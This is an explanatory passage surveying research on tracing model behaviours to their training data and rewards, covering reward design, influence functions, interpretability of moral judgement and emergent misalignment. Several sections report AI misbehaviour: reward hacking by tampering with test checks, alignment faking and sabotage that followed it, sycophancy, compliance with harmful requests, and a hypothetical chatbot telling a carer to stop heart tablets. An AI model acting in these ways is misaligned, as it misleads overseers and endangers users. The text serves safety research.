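The score may combine several rewards. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes training on instructions in Indian languages, with a reward equal to the share of instructions followed, plus 0.3 times the share of words in the right script, minus 0.3 times a measure of repetition. If neither repeats itself, a reply entirely in the wrong script that follows every instruction and a reply entirely in the right script that follows seven out of ten both score 1.0, so developers can't tell them apart from the totals alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends saving the full text of every attempt with each part of its reward, so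 that developers can later ask new questions about an old run.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The best-documented investigation of a learned habit concerns a trivial one, the tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why this began. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not consider this especially alarming.

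Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT then offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. If the models had merely picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

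The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. But mentions of the creatures had also risen from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. Its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to compare attempts the model had made during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with attempts at the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to attempts containing either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

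The four replies about paid care would need the same comparison. Because both groups of attempts were at the same tasks, the researchers could rule out that creature words appeared more often on tasks where scores were high anyway. The comparison doesn't show why the reward favoured those words. Perhaps mentioning a goblin was an easy way to signal playfulness, but OpenAI doesn't say.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but goblins also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, which suggests that the habit had transferred. The habit also spread through reused data. Developers often use a model's attempts from reinforcement learning as fine-tuning examples, so the model can learn a rewarded habit again by copying it. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for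 GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and then others with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often after the personality was retired. This is weak evidence about the reward's effect, because retiring the personality also removed the instructions to be playful. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added an instruction telling Codex not to mention them. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the ban appeared twice and allowed creatures only where they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

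OpenAI does not report a retraining test, which would have meant repeating a training run without the suspect reward and counting how often goblins appeared. Its explanation relies on the comparison of scores, the parallel rise in both conditions and the contents of the fine-tuning data. This evidence is probably enough when the habit is harmless.

### Why a word is easier to trace than a disposition

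*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs, and recommends measuring it against comparable human writing. A program can count mentions of goblins in millions of replies, and people agree about whether a reply contains one. OpenAI could therefore use a word search to notice the rise in mentions, find the setting responsible, and separate the training attempts that mentioned goblins from those that didn't.

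A tendency to side with exhausted carers has no such marker. Telling a carer to rest is good advice, and telling him he may stop his father's tablets is dangerous, but both replies might use the same words, so somebody has to judge each case. A language model given that job may share the fault the developers are looking for, particularly if it learned from similar ratings. Even the creature search needed some judgement, since most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

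The goblins were also easier to trace because they were concentrated in one personality and scored by one reward. A moral disposition might have dozens of small sources. In 2026, Camila Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, was spread so widely through a set of preference examples that they could not filter it out without discarding much of the data.

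### Following one attempt through training

OpenAI traced its goblins to a reward. A more ambitious aim is to find the particular attempts that taught a behaviour, much as researchers use influence functions to look for the responsible examples in fixed training data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to try this for online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts it has just produced. Because the data keeps changing, the method examines one round at a time. The model trains on each round's attempts before producing more, so the data within a round is fixed. The method can therefore use TracIn to score each record in the round by comparing its gradient with that of the behaviour to be explained.

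They applied the method to a simulated car that learns to slow down when it is close behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which the car slowed down and did better than expected, or did something else and did worse, regardless of the traffic around it. Later, the most influential records came from situations that resembled tailing another car. If a chatbot learns in a similar way, it may first learn that comforting people is rewarded and only later, if at all, learn when comfort is inappropriate. An investigator who looked only at conversations about medicines might then miss the attempts that most influenced the chatbot early in training.

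Hu and colleagues also found that the records most harmful to learning tended to have badly wrong advantages. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, for instance, poor moves had received credit. Removing harmful records before each update let the models match ordinary training in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds, depending on the task. In a test with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, the same filtering made the output less toxic and cut the total running time to about a quarter. These gains show that the scores are informative about a single update. But as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, the scores do not measure how the whole of training would have gone without a given record.

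Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, try to estimate that. Suppose that removing one attempt changes the parameters by a small amount Δ. With one training step per round, each later round turns this difference into

Δ_new = (A + B) Δ

A describes how the training step enlarges or shrinks the difference when the attempts stay the same, and B describes the effect of the changed model writing different attempts. For a model with a single parameter, A and B are ordinary numbers. If A is 0.8 and B is 0, only 11 per cent of the difference remains after ten rounds. If B is 0.3 instead, the difference grows to 2.6 times its original size. B can therefore determine whether the effect of an early lucky attempt fades or grows and influences later training.

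Liu and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining two simulated robots without some of the data, and found that B hardly mattered. The estimates had a rank correlation with the actual results of 0.191 for one robot and 0.218 for the other, and including B changed these figures by no more than 0.001. TracIn's correlations were 0.055 and 0.138. But the test covered only two consecutive rounds, which leaves little time for a lucky attempt to lead to more attempts like it, and Liu and colleagues say it is still an open question when B becomes important. They also found that some attempts by a simulated moon lander looked harmful within their own round but proved beneficial later, so a score for one round can have the wrong sign.

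### BehaviorTrace

A planted behaviour makes a fairer test of attribution, because the experimenter already knows which attempts were rewarded for it. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (a "rollout" is an attempt), Nautiyal (2026) built such a test, called BehaviorTrace. He taught a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten fine-tuning examples introduced the link, and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning followed. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the attempts were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method passes if it picks out the attempts that received the bonus.

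An earlier, closely matched experiment suggests that those attempts did affect the behaviour. In it, Nautiyal retrained the model without the boosted attempts, and the share of test prompts that produced the word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other attempts made no difference.

Nautiyal had each attribution method choose as many attempts as there were boosted ones, and about 40 per cent of its choices were correct, compared with about 9 per cent by chance. But ranking the training steps only by the size of their gradients, ignoring "QZXBT", did as well as or better than the best attribution method in two of the three runs.

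This is because the model learns nothing from a group when all four attempts have the same score, since every advantage is then zero. A bonus for some attempts makes the scores differ and produces a large gradient. So the methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, but had not shown that it learned the planted word. Within the early period, no method did noticeably better than guessing. This was partly unavoidable, because Nautiyal had stored only one gradient for each step, shared by all its attempts.

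Nautiyal next calculated a separate gradient for each attempt. By that point in training, between 82 and 93 per cent of attempts contained the word, so an attempt without it was unusual for the model. Ranking attempts by the probability the model assigned them identified the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method. He therefore corrected for probability and compared what remained. In the table, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means that attempts with the word always ranked above those without it.

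| Run | Test prompts that produced the word after training | Score using gradient direction | Score using gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Second | 40% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Third | 70% | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The runs differed only in their random seeds. Gradient direction, which should carry the information about the behaviour, failed in the first run and appeared to work in the second. When Nautiyal had the second model write new attempts, the score for direction dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, too close to guessing to count as a success. A developer who ran the analysis only once could have reported in good faith either that direction worked or that it failed.

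One signal did hold in all three runs. The gradient for the word pointed in a similar direction to the gradient for producing it in the model's own replies, whereas the gradient for a whole reply mostly reflected the rest of the text. Scoring short passages may therefore work better than scoring whole attempts. But "QZXBT" is a single marked word, and Nautiyal leaves open whether scoring short passages would help with a behaviour like sycophancy, which can run through an entire reply.

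His study covers one small model and one training algorithm, and a word search would have found the planted attempts almost perfectly. Its negative results are still discouraging, because a real moral fault would rarely have such a concentrated cause. The training logs held coded fingerprints of the attempts rather than their text, so the attempts in the table are new ones that the saved models wrote afterwards.

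Tracing a disposition to a training pressure may be more realistic than tracing it to particular attempts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. For the chatbot, the pressure might come from one grader that gives comforting replies higher scores. The developers could act on that without knowing which of a million replies had produced the disposition.

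### When cheating on one task changes behaviour on others

The reward that caused a fault may come from a task that has nothing to do with it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded wrong answers in narrow fields such as car maintenance. The models became more broadly harmful. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the researchers suspect that the model already had the harmful tendency and the reward only brought it out.

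Those graders were designed to reward bad answers, but developers more often reward them by accident, through reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the wider effects of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. One trick makes a program stop early with a signal that the test software counts as success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such tricks.

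The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage, none of which the tasks had rewarded. This wider misbehaviour rose sharply at about the point in training when the model learned to cheat. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the cheating led to it.

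In another version, the model's instructions described cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The rewarded tricks were the same, so the score alone cannot explain the difference. As in the experiment with insecure code for a security class, what the model learned seems to have depended on what the act meant in its context. An investigator therefore needs each attempt's instructions as well as its text and score.

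Other results suggest that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour but often does not. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* reports preliminary evidence of wider misbehaviour after fine-tuning on harmless forms of cheating, and calls for more realistic tests. Attempts to repeat Anthropic's result with openly available models have had mixed results. In one, the models usually learned to cheat, but misbehaved more widely only in some runs. The documents about cheating also made two of the four models worse before any reinforcement learning. In another attempt, which used no such documents, two models learned to cheat often but showed almost no wider misbehaviour.

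So the documents are as suspect as the rewards. *Countdown-Code* supports this with a small test in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the answer. When as few as 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating, the model learned to cheat, and later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. An investigator who examined only the reinforcement learning would find a reward that favoured cheating and might never discover that the model had first learned it from a few fine-tuning examples.

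The chatbot's developers would therefore have to check whether the model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, as well as examining the conversations with carers and the raters' preferences. If they have saved copies of the model, they could ask each one about the heart tablets, then look at which rewards were rising when the bad advice began.

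## Moral associations inside the model and the data that formed them

The developers could use saved copies of the chatbot to find out when the bad advice began, but not which associations the model had learned. It might link tiredness with permission to stop caring for someone, or it might agree with anybody who sounds upset. To find out, the developers would have to look inside the model. If they found the association, they could search the training data for examples that strengthened it. That search is broader than one for examples that made a particular answer more likely.

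### Associations between words

Researchers first measured learned associations in word vectors. A word vector is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that represents a word, and training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

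In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used this to measure whether a word is closer to one group of words, A, or to another, B:

association = mean similarity to the words in A − mean similarity to the words in B

Here is an invented example, in which A is "kind" and "honest" and B is "cruel" and "guilty".

| Word | Similarity to "kind" | to "honest" | to "cruel" | to "guilty" | Association |
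|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jill | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Jack | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |

Jill scores 0.4 higher with these vectors. The full test compares groups of words, such as women's names and men's names, and divides the difference between their average associations by the spread of the individual scores. The Moral Choice Machine applied a similar idea to sentences, scoring an action by whether a question about it was closer to an approving answer or a disapproving one.

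In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), Marc-Etienne Brunet and colleagues traced such scores to training documents. They used GloVe, which counts how often words occur near each other across a collection of text and then fits vectors to those counts. Removing a document subtracts known amounts from the counts. If the other vectors stay fixed, each affected word's new vector can be found by solving a small, separate fitting problem, so an influence function suits this task far better than it suits a deep network.

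Brunet and colleagues estimated how removing each document would change associations such as the one between men and science. They used articles from the *New York Times* and Simple English Wikipedia. When they removed sets of documents and retrained the model, the actual changes closely matched the estimates.

For word vectors, researchers can trace an association to the documents behind it and confirm the answer by retraining. This is harder with language models because a word no longer has one fixed vector. "Stop" produces different internal activity in "stop smoking" and "stop his tablets", and a developer has to find the association in that activity before measuring it.

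### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

After each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. Researchers often look for a direction in these lists that corresponds to a concept. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the lists averaged (3, 1) over replies that put the user's comfort first and (1, 1) over other replies. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes v = (1, 0) when scaled to length one. For any new list a, the dot product v · a then measures how far a points in the direction of comfort.

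A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from the model's internal activity, and the comfort direction could serve as one. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the activity as a weighted sum of a few features from a set of thousands. Researchers then name each feature after reading the texts that activate it.

Both tools can find information that the model doesn't use. A probe might detect British spelling in the man's question even though the spelling doesn't affect the advice. To test whether the model uses something, researchers change the activity and see what happens to the output. They can copy activity from another prompt (activation patching), remove a part or a direction (ablation), or add a direction (steering).

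If adding a large amount of the comfort direction produces dangerous advice, the direction can affect the advice, but the model may not normally rely on it. Researchers can test whether it does by removing the direction. Removal may also damage the model more generally, so they compare the results with those of removing random parts of the same size.

### Moral foundations and the wording of dilemmas

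In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory holds that people's moral judgements rest on several distinct concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction matching each of these five concerns in the activity of 14 models. For each concern, they averaged a model's activity over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted its average over other scenarios, some of which involved only breaches of convention.

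They then checked whether the directions worked on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, all five directions distinguished relevant posts from comparison posts. This suggests that pretraining supplies the distinctions. Some of them may be faint, however, because a direction only had to rank a relevant post above a comparison post 55 per cent of the time to count as a success, and guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Later training changed the strength of the directions, but not in a consistent way. It strengthened care in one Llama model and weakened all five foundations in a Qwen model.

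Steering had clearer effects. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the direction moved the answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the amount added. But it also moved answers about political ideology and general values. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign that the model's representations of these subjects are connected, as people's seem to be. A developer who strengthens one moral concern could therefore change the model's answers on other subjects. The test was also a questionnaire, and a model that rates care as more important might not give better advice.

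The wording of a question may affect which associations become active. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one model 54 moral prompts, recorded its most active neurons and grouped them using descriptions written by another AI system. When the prompt was the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing medicine for his dying wife, the groups with medical, chemical, legal and financial descriptions were all larger than any group with an ethical description.

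Many of the other prompts were versions of the trolley problem, in which somebody can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one. When the people were sports fans, the largest group of active neurons concerned sport. When some of them shared the user's faith, the second largest group concerned religion. Neurons with ethical descriptions made up about 5 per cent of those recorded in every set of prompts, but the highest-ranked of them typically came third for trolley problems and ninth for other prompts.

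The model's answers also varied. When the prompt described five wealthy people and one homeless person, its answer was to do nothing, but when the groups swapped places, its answer was to save the five. Dasdan and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt, so the difference could be due to chance.

Dasdan and colleagues also observed the model without changing anything inside it, so the sports neurons may have been active simply because the prompt mentioned sport, and may have had no effect on the verdict. They point out that the small share of ethical neurons does not show that ethics mattered little. The ranking is also fragile, since relabelling one neuron as non-ethical moved the typical position of the first ethical neuron in the trolley problems from third to sixth or seventh.

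### Moral content, norms in general or the word "morally"

Even researchers who do intervene can misread what they find. Suppose removing some part of a model changes how it completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) point out in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that this prompt is about morality, asks for a judgement of somebody's conduct and contains the word "morally". The part could be responding to any of these, so the change alone doesn't show that it is a moral component.

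One study examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers began with 73 pairs of moral phrases, each with a better and a worse version. They ran each model on the worse version, replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, and measured how far the model's verdict moved. In each model, they selected the ten heads whose effects differed most between moral pairs and neutral ones.

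Almost every head had a larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones, so a larger effect alone does not show that a head specialises in moral judgement. Liga and colleagues therefore compared each head's share of the total effect. Suppose a head moves the verdict by 0.3 on a moral pair and 0.1 on a neutral pair, and the effects of all the heads add up to 1.5 and 0.5. The head's effect is three times as large on the moral pair, but it accounts for a fifth of the total in both cases.

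They also wrote three kinds of new pairs to test the heads on, because heads tend to look better on the examples researchers used to choose them.

| Kind of pair | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Another norm (here prudence) | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | Forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
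| Description | The harvest after a season of steady rain | The harvest after a season of severe drought |

The other norms also included etiquette, taste and the proper use of evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. Liga and colleagues used these ratings to select 80 moral pairs, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptions. Each phrase appeared once before "is morally" and once before a plain "is". The researchers wrote down their hypotheses, and how they would interpret each result, before running any model on the new pairs.

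If the ten heads respond to moral content, they should account for a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. If they respond to any judgement of conduct, the two shares should be about equal. If they respond to the word "morally", their share should fall sharply when the word is missing.

The ten heads' share for moral pairs was about equal to their share for other norms. With the word "morally", the ratio of the moral share to the other was 1.00 (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90, and the ten heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads. So the models seem to use much the same heads to judge moral violations, such as mocking a child, and breaches of other norms, such as forgetting a tent.

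The heads apparently help the model tell good from bad wherever people are involved, so even "judgement of conduct" seems too narrow a description of their role. As a further control, Liga and colleagues wrote phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody is to blame, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these phrases as on the pairs about non-moral norms.

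The models also depend partly on these heads. Removing them reduced the preference for the better version of a moral pair by about a fifth, and by at least as much for other norms. On 400 short scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, which other researchers wrote, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for removing ten random heads.

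The effect was less consistent when the models had to choose between two phrases labelled "Option A" and "Option B". Removing these heads weakened the preference more than removing any of the random sets did in only about half of the models. The findings therefore apply mainly to verdicts in words such as "good" and "wrong". The chatbot's reply about the tablets contained no such verdict, and Liga and colleagues did not test conversations.

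By contrast, the sparse autoencoder features that had seemed moral in the first search mostly responded to the word "morally". A phrase about a harvest, followed by "is morally", activated them 70 to 99 per cent as strongly as a moral phrase. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33 per cent of its earlier level. A developer who used these features to search the training data might therefore find texts that contain that word rather than texts that taught a moral lesson. The autoencoders also missed most of what changed between the better and worse versions of a pair, so the models may contain moral features that the autoencoders did not capture.

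The models still seem able to tell morality from manners. When Liga and colleagues had them complete phrases ending in "is a matter of", the models favoured the category that human raters had chosen 81 to 92 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The researchers also removed a direction that carries this information from the eight smallest models. In seven of them, this weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent and affected other verdicts less or not at all.

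The same study shows how easily a probe can mislead about which heads affect the verdict. A classifier identified the norm at stake 83 per cent of the time from the output of the ten chosen heads, and did equally well with ten random heads, which affect the verdict far less.

Shared heads make tracing harder. If a model uses the same heads to judge theft and rudeness, training examples about rudeness might change its judgments about theft, and an investigator who searched only the moral examples would miss them. This is a guess, because Liga and colleagues did not study training data.

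### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, which spreads from one subject to others, also suggests that different kinds of judgement share parts of the model. To explain it, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning on bad examples.

One feature controlled the harmful behaviour more strongly than the others. In ordinary text, it was most active on the words of morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it a toxic persona feature. Adding it to the original model's activity made the model give harmful answers, and subtracting it from the activity of misaligned models made them behave better. Together, these tests are good evidence that the feature affects the behaviour. The name is less certain, because it comes from people reading the texts that activate the feature.

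If this account is right, removing the bad examples would address only part of the cause, because the model had already learned in pretraining how villains talk.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues start from a description of a trait. A language model uses it to write instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and questions likely to reveal it. The persona vector is the average activity inside the model being studied over replies that show the trait, minus the average over replies that don't. They made vectors for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to invent facts. Adding a vector to a model's activity while it wrote made the trait stronger. When they fine-tuned models on various datasets, the shift in activity along a vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model then showed.

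Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, took a direction from one misaligned model and used it to suppress harmful behaviour in models that had learned from different bad data. A shared direction is useful for repair, but it makes the behaviour harder to trace to its training data. If unsafe medical advice and reckless financial advice push a model in much the same direction, an investigator who finds that direction active cannot tell from it which advice the model learned from.

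### Searching the training data for a concept

The influence functions described earlier often used the probability of one exact reply as the behaviour f. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rest of the formula but sets f = v · a, the model's activity in the direction of a concept while it processes a test example. The score then estimates how much a training example strengthened the concept, so the exact wording of a reply should matter less.

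In one test, a model had recommended violent revenge in a reply that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, which used a vector representing evil, pointed to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues also show that two cheaper methods are rough approximations of theirs. The projection difference compares a training reply with the reply the model would have written itself, and measures the gap along the concept's direction. The vector filter looks only at the training reply:

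projection difference = v · (activity for the training reply − activity for the model's own reply)

vector filter = v · (activity for the training reply)

The comfort direction, v = (1, 0), shows how they can disagree.

| Training reply | Its activity | Activity for the model's own reply | Projection difference | Vector filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a carer to skip the tablets | (2.5, 4) | (0.5, 3) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
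| Tells a carer to have a nap | (3, 1) | (2.8, 1) | 0.2 | 3.0 |

The reply about the nap offers more comfort, so the vector filter ranks it first. But the model would already give nearly the same reply, so it has little to learn from it. The projection difference accounts for this, but it requires the model to write a reply to every training prompt. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 and Concept Influence 1,170.

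To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets. Half of each dataset was ordinary, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. A language model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil or for sycophancy. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining lowered the ratings substantially. Training on only the top 10 or 20 per cent of examples could produce a model rated more evil than one trained on the full set. With insecure code, the evil rating was near 1 after training on the full set and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

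Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The methods that need less computation also did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as the medical advice did. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful mathematics examples, which don't resemble anything people would call evil. The filter may therefore be least reliable when the cause of a fault looks unrelated to it, which is when developers most need help.

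The methods ranked differently on a more realistic dataset of conversations that volunteers had written for an open assistant. About 2 to 3 per cent of the conversations were toxic. Training on all the English conversations improved a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 but raised its rating for evil from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5 per cent that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same score of 67 and an evil rating of 0.8. No other method did better. All these ratings are very low on a scale of 100, so the test provides little evidence about serious faults.

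This method depends on choosing the right concept. Kowal and colleagues searched for evil and then measured the same concept. The advice about the heart tablets was warm and friendly, so searching the chatbot's training data with a vector for evil might turn up nothing that explained it. The developers could try a vector for sycophancy, or make one from examples of siding with tired carers, but they would be guessing at the cause before they searched.

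### A harmful habit in published training data

One way to avoid this guess is to derive the direction from the fault itself. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) did this for a fault that nobody had planted in OLMo 2, an open model with published training data. The model refuses to suggest hurtful things to yell at one's parents, but it sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Across 120 requests of this kind, it gave harmful replies 7.6 per cent of the time.

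OLMo 2 almost never did this before direct preference optimisation, a late stage of its training. This stage uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, to make the model more likely to write replies like the accepted one. OLMo 2 trained on 378,341 such pairs. Twenty language models wrote the replies, and GPT-4o graded them.

Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 harmful prompts that the model had begun to comply with. For each prompt, they subtracted the internal activity for the earlier model's harmless reply from the activity for the later model's harmful reply, then averaged the differences into a single vector. They also subtracted the activity for the rejected reply from that for the accepted reply in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of this difference to the vector. In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful and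 GPT-4o had preferred the reply that complied over the one that refused.

In a steering test before retraining, adding the vector to the earlier model raised the share of harmful replies from 0 to 29 per cent when the request included a harmless instruction, but had little effect when it did not. The vector therefore seems to represent this particular fault rather than harmfulness in general.

They then removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched them so that the refusal became the accepted reply, and repeated the whole stage. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies afterwards.

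| How they ranked the pairs | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Similarity of gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Toxicity, as rated by a language model | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Similarity to the vector | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The vector did best with 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better with 3,000. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the vector, compared with $320 with gradients and $500 with the toxicity ratings. Switching pairs produced the lowest rate of harmful replies, but switching 30,000 random pairs also reduced the rate, from 7.6 to 5.0 per cent. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from weakening this stage of training as a whole, and the models trained on switched pairs also got somewhat worse at mathematics.

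Removing data according to which model wrote it was simpler and worked slightly better. Some of the twenty language models had written far more than their share of the top-ranked accepted replies. Removing everything written by the four worst models reduced harmful replies to 2.3 per cent, or to 1.2 per cent when the researchers compared each pair with the 150 individual differences instead of their average. A company could stop using such models to write its training data without having to examine 30,000 conversations.

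Xiao and Aranguri did not know in advance what to look for, so they took random user prompts and random training pairs. They compared the change in the model's reply to each prompt with the difference within each pair, and grouped those that matched. One group contained longer answers to greetings, and another bold headings. A third linked harmful requests with detailed instructions to the pairs that rewarded compliance. People still had to read the groups and recognise the dangerous one. The study covers one fault in one family of models, because few other developers publish the training data and saved copies of the model that such a study needs.

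### Tracing a component or a formula

Researchers can also ask which training examples formed a particular part of a model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies influence functions to parts whose function researchers think they understand. Its main example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Jack Smith" appeared earlier in a text and "Jack" appears again, the head makes "Smith" more likely. The method measures the part's function with a suitable test and uses EK-FAC to estimate how much each training example helped or hindered that function.

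This works only if researchers know which part of the model to examine. They know this for induction heads, but nobody has identified a part of the chatbot that makes it side with tired carers. The ten heads in the study by Liga and colleagues would be a poor substitute, because a training example that strengthened them might have taught the model about crying children, tents or raffles.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, avoid the need for a known part by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour. They studied when a Llama model with 3 billion parameters refuses a request. The formula predicts refusal from 75 features of a sparse autoencoder:

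predicted refusal = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₅x₇₅

Here x₁ is the activity of the first feature, and w₁ is its fitted weight. Refusal is the log probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't".

Habibi and colleagues then took 200 fine-tuning examples, simulated one training step on each, and calculated how the weights would change. An example can alter how strongly the feature responds to a request, or how likely the model is to refuse at a given level of feature activity. In the chatbot's case, one conversation might make the model detect tiredness more readily, while another might make it more likely to give in to tired users. An ordinary influence score would combine the two effects, even though a developer might welcome the first and want to prevent the second.

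Some features that respond to requests for stereotypes about religious or ethnic groups had negative weights, so the formula predicted compliance when they were active. Habibi and colleagues interpret this as a gap in the original model's safety training.

Many of the 200 examples mainly affected features other than the ones they should have affected. Retraining without these examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all 200. This suggests that the scores contain useful information, but the formula describes the model poorly. On an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests, it predicted refusals correctly 69.6 per cent of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 68.0 per cent of the time. It did better on a balanced set of harmful requests, where it was right 63.9 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.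 If the chatbot's developers fitted such a formula and found a large weight on tiredness, they would still need to steer or remove that feature to check that it affected the advice before deleting any conversations.

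## Whether a model's stated reasons show what caused its decision

The chatbot's developers might also ask it why it told the man he could stop giving his father the heart tablets. It could give three kinds of answer. It might give reasons for this reply, for example that the man sounded exhausted and carers need permission to rest. It might describe a general disposition, such as siding with people who are upset. Or it might say where the disposition came from, for example that the people who rated its replies preferred the comforting ones.

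The developers can test the model's stated reasons by changing the man's message and asking again, and the disposition it claims by asking many other questions. To test the claim about the raters, they would need the ratings and would probably have to retrain the model. A language model can make all three kinds of claim fluently whether or not they are true, because its pretraining text is full of people explaining themselves.

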